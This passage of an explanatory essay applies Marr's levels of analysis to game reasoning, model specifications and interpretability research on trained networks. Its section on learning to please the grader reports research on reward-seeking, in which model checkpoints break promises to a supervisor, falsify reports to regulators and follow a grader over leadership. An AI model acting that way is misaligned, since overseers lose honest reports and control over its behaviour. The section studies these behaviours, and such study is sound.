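In the game above, 2 is less than 4 and 3 is more than 2, so under the rule Player 1 should let the marble roll, which is correct. But the rule leaves out the prizes in D. Suppose the prizes were A (3, 1), B (4, 3), C (1, 2) and D (2, 4), with Player 1's prize first in each pair. Under the rule, Player 1 should still let the marble roll, but this time he would choose D at the end, so Player 2 would also let it roll to get her 4. Player 1 would finish with 2 instead of the 3 he could have had by stopping at once. Someone who relies on this shortcut makes predictable mistakes, so in this case their moves are evidence of the procedure they use.

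Formally, the meaning of such a rule is the set of all strategies that obey it. When the condition is false, the rule allows any move. Rules can be combined with "·", which gives the strategies that obey both rules, or "+", which gives the strategies that obey at least one. These definitions belong to the computational level. For instance, reversing the order of the two comparisons doesn't change the formula's meaning, although a person who made them in reverse order would look at the prizes in a different order.

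A researcher specifies the procedure by translating the formula into a cognitive model. The group first did this in ACT-R, a program that simulates human vision, memory and movement, with limits that psychologists have tested on many tasks. For each comparison in the formula, the researcher writes if–then rules for the model to find the two prizes on the screen, look at them, store them and compare them. Each of the model's temporary stores holds only one item, and saving an intermediate result typically takes 200 milliseconds. The model therefore predicts a response time and a sequence of glances as well as a move.

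ACT-R models can also learn, because a rule that leads to a wrong answer becomes less likely to run again. The group suggested that a model might start with forward reasoning and gradually switch to backward induction after enough mistakes.

Ghosh and Verbrugge later used a newer architecture, PRIMs, which builds on ACT-R but splits its rules into smaller operations, such as copying or comparing a single item. They also added formulas for what a player believes at a given point in the game, including beliefs about the other player's beliefs. They needed these formulas because people often face opponents who don't follow backward induction. In an experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, a first player following backward induction would have ended the game immediately, but only 37 of 662 games ended that way. Players may have suspected their opponents were generous, or may not have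 been able to reason that many steps ahead.

The new experiment had 50 participants and a computer opponent that often began with a strange move. In one game, the computer could have ended the game at once with three marbles but let play continue. A player using backward induction ignores this move and considers only the choices that remain. With forward induction, which is different from forward reasoning, the player looks for a plan that would make the move sensible, such as hoping for a bigger prize later. A single formula matched the decisions of more than 84% of participants. But Ghosh and Verbrugge note that a formula alone cannot predict reaction times, so they built and ran PRIMs models of two simple strategies.

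These strategies differ clearly in a game proposed for a later experiment. The participant gets 2 by stopping at once and 1 if the computer stops next. If neither stops, the participant chooses between 4 and 3.

- A **myopic** player looks only one step ahead, compares 2 with 1, and stops.
- An **own-payoff** player sees the 4 and continues, without considering what the computer wants.

The computer would get 3 by stopping but only 1 if it continued and the participant then took the 4, so a rational computer would stop. By backward induction, the participant should therefore stop at once. The myopic player makes the right move without thinking about the opponent.

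The approximate average times for the first decision in the two games that Ghosh and Verbrugge tested were:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Own-payoff model | just over 8 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Myopic model | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Participants | just over 8 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The own-payoff model fitted very well, but the test was easy to pass. It included only participants whose choices mostly matched the own-payoff strategy, and it compared the model with only one other. Neither model includes reasoning about the opponent, and one that did might also have taken about eight seconds. The result does rule out that these participants looked only one step ahead. Their choices alone could not have ruled this out if, say, they had continued out of generosity or by mistake.

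### The muddy children

How a player represents a situation matters as much as the order of the steps. Isaac and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known logic puzzle. Three children, Ann, Ben and Cara, have been playing outside, and Ann and Ben have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. Nobody answers. When he asks again, Ann and Ben both say they are muddy.

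Ann can see that Ben is muddy and Cara is clean. If Ben were the only muddy child, he would have seen no mud on the others and answered the first time. He didn't, so Ann must be muddy too. Ben reasons the same way about Ann. Once Cara has heard them both answer, she knows she is clean, because if all three had been muddy, Ann and Ben would each have seen two muddy children and would still have been unsure.

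Standard epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, represents this by listing every possible distribution of mud. Each child is either muddy or clean, so three children make 2³ = 8 possibilities and *n* children make 2ⁿ. The model also records which possibilities each child cannot tell apart. The father's statement and the children's silence then eliminate possibilities until someone knows the answer.

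In *A Note on a Generalization of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, Gierasimczuk and Szymanik found a much smaller model that tracks only numbers. With *n* children, the total number of muddy ones can be anything from 0 to *n*, which gives *n* + 1 possibilities. The number of muddy children that any one child can see ranges from 0 to *n* − 1, which adds *n* more, so the model needs 2*n* + 1 states. For three children that is 7 instead of 8, but for twenty it is 41 instead of 1,048,576.

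In the example, the father's statement rules out a total of 0. Ann sees one muddy child, so the total must be 1 or 2. The silence after the father's first question rules out 1, so she knows she is the second muddy child. The same method works if the father says most of the children are muddy. A child who sees only one muddy forehead then knows immediately that she is muddy too.

The smaller model works because the father's statements are about how many children are muddy. If he said "Ann or Ben is muddy", it would also matter which children were muddy. But where both models apply, they give the same answers, so they differ only at the algorithmic level. Isaac and colleagues use the tractable cognition thesis to argue that people are unlikely to keep an exponentially large list of possibilities in their heads. This makes the larger model implausible as psychology, but it doesn't show that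 people use the smaller one. Researchers would need evidence like that collected for Marble Drop to find out whether they do.

### Language models in sequential games

Researchers have mostly compared language models with people by their answers. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compared language models' predictions of the payoffs of 121 games with people's predictions and with the values from game theory. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came closer to both than the other language models did, but its predictions were still far from the game-theoretic values. o1 dates from 2024, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what current models can do.

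Even a perfect match would not show which procedure the system used. It could predict a payoff by simulating how the game would go or by recognising features of its rules. The same researchers found that a simple statistical model captured some of the variation in people's predictions using only a list of each game's features, without simulating any play.

*LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) proposes choosing the procedure in advance. An agent built on a language model would work through a game by backward induction, so that people could trace how it reached its decision. In Marble Drop, it would write down Player 1's choice between C and D, use that to work out Player 2's choice, and then choose the first move. The recorded steps produce the move if ordinary software passes each result to the next step. But if the language model only writes an explanation in the form of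 backward induction, it may have arrived at the move in some other way.

Comparing a player's moves in two games can reveal some shortcuts. In the game where the prizes are A (3, 1), B (4, 3), C (1, 2) and D (2, 4), Player 1 should stop at once. If we swap his prizes in C and D, he would choose C at the end, so Player 2 would stop at B, and Player 1 should let the marble roll. A language model that used the shortcut rule from earlier would let it roll in both games. But no pair of games can distinguish backward induction from forward reasoning with backtracking, because both always give the right move. To tell them apart, we need evidence about the intermediate steps, such as a person's eye movements or a network's activations.

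## Which function is a trained network meant to compute, and which does it compute?

In Marble Drop, anyone can work out the right first move and compare a player's choice with it. When a language model gives advice or edits someone's files, there is often no agreed right answer. "The function the model computes" can also mean three things. The intended function is what the designers want the model to compute. The rewarded function is whatever would score highest in training. The learned function is what the trained network computes, including on inputs that were not in its training data.

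Researchers who apply Marr's levels to neural networks usually start with the function the network is rewarded for computing. Hamrick and Mohamed, for example, describe the goal of an Atari-playing agent as maximising its reward. They then consider the complaint that such an agent doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. One possible reply is that its objective didn't require this knowledge. Designers who want a system that understands objects should perhaps make finding objects part of the objective.

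### A coin at the end of the level

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known example in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

To separate all three functions, suppose the agent starts in the middle of each level and the scoring program awards a point whenever the agent touches something yellow. Suppose also that the coin is the only yellow thing in the training levels.

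| Level | Intended: get the coin | Rewarded: touch something yellow | Learned: run right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow coin at the right (every training level) | right | right | right |
| Yellow coin at the left | left | left | right |
| Silver coin up a ladder, yellow flower at the left | up | left | right |

The agent earns every point in training, so the designers can't detect a problem from its score or its moves. The intended and rewarded functions differ because the scoring program doesn't accurately measure what the designers want, and a better program would make them match. But that alone would not change the agent, which would still earn every point by running right. To change the learned function, the designers would also have to vary the coin's position during training.

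### Specifications in ordinary language

Some developers now publish the function they intend their language models to compute, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that it leaves out training recipes and internal formats because these may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. The Model Spec is therefore a specification in the sense used here, and it gives reasons for many of its rules, as Marr wanted a computational theory to do.

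The current Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations that their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance under five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people to act for themselves, and take care over its work and the people it affects. The spec still has a chain of command for conflicting instructions. Nobody can override OpenAI's hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Other rules are defaults, so a user who asks for mockery can usually have it, despite a general policy against abuse.

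Parts of this come close to a formal specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a developer who instructs a model to answer every message with exactly one haiku, and a user who then asks for three to choose from. The developer's instruction has more authority, so the model should write only one, and a program could more or less check whether it did.

No program could check in the same way whether a model acted "with care", because much of the Model Spec consists of considerations to balance rather than formulas that are true or false of a given game, as in ATL. Under its guidance on side effects, an agent should avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal and prevent nasty surprises, while also finishing the task quickly. Suppose an agent has to free disk space before a deadline and finds a large folder of old records that may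 not have a backup. Deleting the folder takes a second but can't be undone, and moving it takes an hour. The considerations have no assigned weights, so two careful readers could agree on the facts and still disagree about what the agent should do.

OpenAI argues that this is unavoidable. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but it cannot determine which trade-offs to make when people's values differ.

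Anthropic relies on judgment even more openly. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers the Claude models, generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any suitable rules itself and to find the best action where those rules fail. Some hard constraints remain, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. According to Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the document is 84 pages long and is written primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people.

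In a hard case, then, part of the specification amounts to "do what good judgment recommends". Like the strategy "be successful" in a finite game, this is correct but doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the winning moves. The documents rule out some actions and name what to weigh, but two models could weigh the same considerations differently and both comply with the documents. If the network's own judgment has to fill that gap, an observer needs some other standard for deciding whether it judged well.

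In a passage of the October Model Spec quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against both following instructions only literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. This leaves open how likely the regret must be before the model mentions it, and how often the model should raise the matter. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and therefore don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI said it aimed to choose examples near important boundaries. Examples far from them rule out few of the functions that OpenAI might have meant.

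### From the document to the model

Guo and Wolfe measured how closely OpenAI's models followed an earlier version of the Model Spec, using 596 prompts that covered 225 of its clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response using the Model Spec and a short rubric, giving it five scores from 1 to 7. A response counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

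The percentages are only a rough guide to ordinary use, because the prompts were simple and Guo and Wolfe did not weight them by importance. The best-scoring model was also the grader, and may have favoured its own responses. Guo and Wolfe found that the grader was more accurate when it had a rubric, a note on what compliance meant in each case, even though the Model Spec should in theory be enough to grade a response. When a grader and a person disagreed during validation of the rubrics, the researchers had to work out whether the rubric, the grader or the person was wrong.

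OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the document or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. In both cases, training rewards something other than what the designers now want. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, as the coin agent did. In the last two cases, the network has learned something different from what the designers rewarded, even if they rewarded the right thing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI still described the Model Spec as behaviour it was working toward.

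A written specification can also help shape the rewarded function. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Whatever ranks the responses has to interpret the document, so the network learns from that interpretation as well as from the document itself.

### What next-token prediction predicts

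The behaviour and inner workings of a trained network are hard to interpret, but people define its training objective explicitly. Ku and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the objective, which they call something "we understand well". For next-token prediction, the score that training tries to reduce is:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t* in a text of *T* tokens, and *P* is the probability the network assigned to it given the earlier tokens. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, while one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each possible next token follows the earlier ones in text of that kind.

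This is the objective from which R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted GPT-4's uneven counting. Bayes' rule gives the idea behind their argument:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the prompt, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. In an invented example, a network has to count a list of 29 letters but reads the list imperfectly, so its evidence fits 29 only three times as well as 30. If 30 is five times as common in text, the odds of 29 against 30 are 3 × 1 to 1 × 5, or 3 to 5, and the network wrongly gives 30 the higher probability. With a list of 30 letters and evidence of the same quality, the odds in favour of 30 are 3 × 5 to 1, or 15 to 1, so the network is almost sure to be right. If the network read the list perfectly, the wrong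 answer wouldn't fit at all, and how common it was would make no difference.

GPT-4 was right far more often at 30 than at 29, whereas a program written to count would be equally reliable at both. McCoy's group found a similar gap when they asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but 13% of the time when the message was an unlikely string of words.

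These figures are dated, since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. By the same argument, this should shrink the gap, because a model that numbers the letters one at a time has much stronger evidence for 29. Ku and colleagues report a comparable improvement on choices between gambles. Language models that wrote out their reasoning almost always chose the gamble with the highest expected value, while models that answered directly were erratic and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

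McCoy's argument is compatible with a model that never miscounts, because perfect evidence outweighs any difference in how common the answers are. The argument is therefore useful for choosing what to test, but a poor basis for predicting how reliable a particular model will be.

### Bayesian models and tests of coherence

Cognitive scientists also compare a system with an ideal solution, as in rational analysis. A Bayesian model specifies what to conclude from given evidence and prior beliefs, so researchers can work backwards from a system's conclusions to the prior beliefs that would justify them.

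Suppose a cook makes only two kinds of cake, which take 30 or 60 minutes to bake. A visitor looks into the kitchen at a random moment and learns that a cake has been in the oven for 20 minutes. The visitor is twice as likely to arrive at the 20-minute point of a 30-minute bake as of a 60-minute one, because a minute is twice as large a share of the shorter bake. If a language model gives the 30-minute cake a probability of 80%, its odds are 4 to 1. Dividing by two gives prior odds of 2 to 1, so the model is behaving as though two in three cakes were the 30-minute kind.

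A single answer like this is weak evidence, because some prior will fit almost any answer. But the same prior also predicts that the model will still answer 80% at 25 minutes and zero at 35. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues used a similar Bayesian model to recover GPT-4's assumptions about how long or how large various things tend to be. Later work used repeated rounds of questions to recover its assumptions about causes and about speculative events such as the development of superhuman AI.

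Tests of coherence don't require anyone to know the right probabilities. For any events *A* and *B*, the rules of probability require that:

$$P(A)+P(\neg A)-1=0$$

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\wedge B)-P(A\vee B)=0$$

If a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%, at least one answer must be wrong, because the two probabilities minus 1 should equal zero and here they give 0.1. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for many such judgments and found that the results differed systematically from zero, in much the same pattern as people's. When they repeated a question, GPT-4's answers, like people's, varied most for events of middling probability and least for events it judged nearly certain or nearly impossible. A system that imagined a few cases and counted how many contained the event would show this pattern, but random errors near the ends of the scale might also produce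 it, so the test does not show which algorithm GPT-4 uses.

Whether this incoherence counts as an error depends on which function we mean. The designers presumably want consistent probabilities. But the training text contains many incoherent human judgments, so a network could lower its loss by reproducing them. The probabilities that a language model writes in its answers about the world fail to add up to 1, although those it assigns to possible next tokens always do.

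Imitation may also explain why language models, like people, are more likely to accept an argument as valid when its conclusion is believable. But it doesn't explain why, when researchers asked language models to predict how people would choose between gambles, the models predicted far more rational choices than people make.

### Learning to please the grader

After learning to predict text, current models usually go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code the model wrote, or another trained model.

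A network could do well in this stage by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call the second strategy reward-seeking. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research told them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader.

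They trained copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. The choice makes no difference to how the code runs. If *R* is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants double, leadership single}) - R(\text{grader wants single, leadership double})$$

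For example, shares of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers needed the opposing preference because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing. They put the claims into training documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve a claim in the prompt or recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, copies saved at different points in a training run that improved the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 without any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests and three choices of style, grew during the run, though the growth was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. Gaps between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

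The researchers then replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
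|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise most of the time, even though leadership now wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

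Results for the other authorities were comparatively flat, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. The researchers found no rival explanation that accounted for the whole trend. They tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the one trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. In a model that another group had trained to cheat on its tasks, the average gap on one choice of style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. In a second model with similar training, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

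The o3 checkpoints were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe a product that people used. But related signs have appeared in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

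The function a model learns can still differ from its training objective even if the model pursues reward. In these experiments, the model acted on false beliefs about its grader and followed preferences that the real grader had never had. Even a thorough reward-seeker computes the rewarded function only where its beliefs about the grader are accurate, and where no grader exists, the objective does not determine what it will do.

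### How much an objective settles

The case for starting from the training objective is that it has led to successful predictions. McCoy's group reasoned from next-token prediction to find weaknesses in GPT-4 that its fluent answers would not have suggested. Højmark and colleagues used similar reasoning to expect that reward-seeking would grow, because following the grader earns a high score under almost any reward.

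Still, what we understand about the objective is mainly its formula. The function with the lowest possible loss also depends on the training text, and nobody can write that function down. When reinforcement learning uses another trained model as the grader, people have to study that model to discover even the scoring rule.

The deeper objection is that an objective scores a network only on the inputs that occur in training. Suppose a network answers yes or no to inputs with ten yes-or-no features, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. If training covers 1,000 of them, a function can give any answers on the other 24 and still get a perfect score, so 2²⁴ different functions, nearly 17 million, do equally well. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, and training covers a tiny fraction of them.

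A network's design and training procedure favour some functions over others, or it would never do better than chance on new inputs. The objection is that this preference comes from somewhere other than the objective, so knowing the objective doesn't tell us which function the network learned. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about motives. Even if a model could be one that wants a high reward on its current task, other motives close to that one are at least as plausible. For instance, it might please its grader to avoid being modified.

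The remedy for the coin agent is to retrain it with the coin in new places. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would stop reward-seeking, because each new training task comes with a grader whose preferences the model can follow. Tests on new inputs have a related weakness, since a model may suspect a test and change its behavior. In one of their transcripts, a model noticed a stated grader preference, took it for a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 likewise treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

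## How do researchers recover the algorithm inside a trained network?

A trained network's wrong answers are often better evidence of its algorithm than its right answers, and its activations are better still. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that infers the algorithm from the network's weights and activations.

### Mistakes and similarity ratings

Some methods from psychology need only a system's answers. People who take in several objects at a glance sometimes mix up their features, and may report a red circle when shown a red square and a blue circle. Looking at the objects one at a time mostly prevents this. Ku and colleagues report that language models with image input make similar mistakes. The models easily find an object with a unique colour or shape. They do worse when the target is, say, the only red square among red circles and blue squares, and worse still as the number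 of objects grows. This suggests that the models process the objects in parallel.

A model's similarity ratings give evidence about its representations. Researchers asked GPT-3 to rate how similar pairs of musical notes are. The ratings fell as the notes got further apart but rose again at an octave, so a spiral with one turn per octave fits them best. People's ratings have the same shape. However, the model may have learned from its training text that people treat notes an octave apart as alike. The spiral would then describe its answers and perhaps nothing inside it.

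### Probes and patches

With access to a network's activations, researchers can look for a representation directly by training a probe, a small model that reads one quantity off the activations. To find out whether a language model represents the sum when it reaches the equals sign in "8+5=", they record its activations at that point on many addition problems, fit a probe to some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe works, the activations contain the sum, but the network may never use this information.

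Activation patching tests whether the network uses it:

1. Run the network on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second prompt, but replace the activations at one place with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) swapped activations to study how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose weights are public, adds months. When asked which month comes two months after April, the model should answer June. The researchers located the part of the activations that carried the starting month and replaced it with the same part from a question about October. The model then answered December, two months after October. Such swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the neurons of layer 18. Just after those neurons, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell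 by about 80 percentage points, so the model probably combines the month with the number to be added in that layer's neurons.

Ablation is a cruder intervention. Researchers set a component to zero or to its average value, which shows whether the network needs the component on those inputs but not what the component does. Even a successful patch tests only one step of a proposed algorithm. A formal theory called causal abstraction deals with how many steps have to match the network.

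### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number *p*, and keeping the remainder, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with *p* = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started getting nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

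The algorithm they found in the weights turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle, and combines those of the two inputs:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

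$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then zero and its cosine is 1.

To add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. So 8 becomes 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 becomes 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The first formula gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5. The second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, or two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

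With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours get almost the same score. The network separates them by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and that wrong answer scores only about 1.4.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs increased the loss substantially, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines without changing the accuracy.

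They could also watch the algorithm develop. It formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. Performance jumped only afterwards, when a penalty on large weights led the training program to remove the memorised answers. Someone who looked only at the network's answers would have concluded that it learned to add all at once.

### Clocks and pizzas

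Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar networks with *p* = 59. Both used attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer. One could learn how heavily to weight each input, while the other always weighted them equally. Both learned the task, but the researchers concluded that only the first used Nanda's algorithm, which they called the clock.

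The second, they argued, used a method they called the pizza. This method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies inside the circle, in the direction of seven o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs whose answer is 2 lie on one line, which runs from one o'clock through the centre to seven o'clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

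The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The scores reflect this:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

These are the scores for the right answer, 2, on a 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
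| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

When 59 numbers are equally spaced around a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The pizza network compensated by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. Its accuracy was 33% when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle and 91% when they left it three.

The formulas also let researchers tell the two algorithms apart. In a pizza network, the score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the score depended on this distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Other networks they trained ran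 several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel or used more complicated methods.

### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping groups, dispute that these are separate algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In that range, 13 numbers meet the first condition and 7 meet the second, but only the number 10 meets both.

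A prime such as 59 can't be split up in this way, but each frequency does something similar. It favours a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of *p*, and they found this in networks of several designs. They describe the algorithm as a template, like a search method that programmers can write with different data structures, so clocks and pizzas can both be ways of filling it in.

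In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that the networks differ even in these details. They examined the input to the first layer of neurons after attention. A clock should already have added the angles by then, so the points for all pairs of inputs should form a circle, whereas a pizza should have produced midpoints, which fill a disc. They found discs in both designs across hundreds of networks, and in the clock network that Zhong's group had published. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

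Nanda's formula for the output scores can still be right, since the neurons could do the multiplication that attention does in the clock account. A shared disc alone also doesn't explain why Zhong's two networks scored so differently on dependence on distance.

Whether the networks share an algorithm therefore depends partly on how finely one describes it:

| Description | Do the clock and pizza networks match? |
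|---|---|
| The remainder of *a* + *b* | Yes |
| Use several frequencies and keep the answer they all favour | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Add angles, or take midpoints | No for Zhong and colleagues, yes for Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| The exact weights | No, and two pizza networks would not match either |

Which row to choose depends on what one wants to predict. The template predicts how many frequencies a network needs for a larger *p*, and the midpoint account predicts which pairs will be hardest for it. But once someone has chosen the third row, the dispute over whether a particular network takes midpoints is about evidence.

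Recovering the algorithm also depends on choosing a suitable mathematical description. Earlier researchers thought that networks trained on modular multiplication used nearly every frequency, without any simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a simple pattern appears when one lists the numbers as powers of a single number. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply them, one can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. This is correct because 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. The networks turn multiplication into addition in this way, then add the exponents on a circle.

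### Features and attribution graphs

Language models are harder to study, partly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse dictionary. They train a second network to rewrite each list of activations *h* as a sum of a few entries from a very long list:

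$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activation, called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. Training penalises both errors and large numbers of active features, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any given text. A researcher then reads passages that strongly activate a feature and gives the feature a label such as "Texas". A dictionary suggests which representations a model has, but it doesn't show the steps that connect them.

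Attribution graphs are meant to supply the steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them as follows:

1. Train features that read a model's activations at one layer and reproduce the output of its neurons at that layer and later ones. Substituting them for the neurons gives a replacement model.
2. For one prompt, add whatever the features got wrong as separate error terms, and hold the attention pattern fixed. The replacement now gives exactly the original output.
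3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. A feature with activation 2 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.
4. Remove the parts that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and errors while losing a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. Change the remaining features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

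*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

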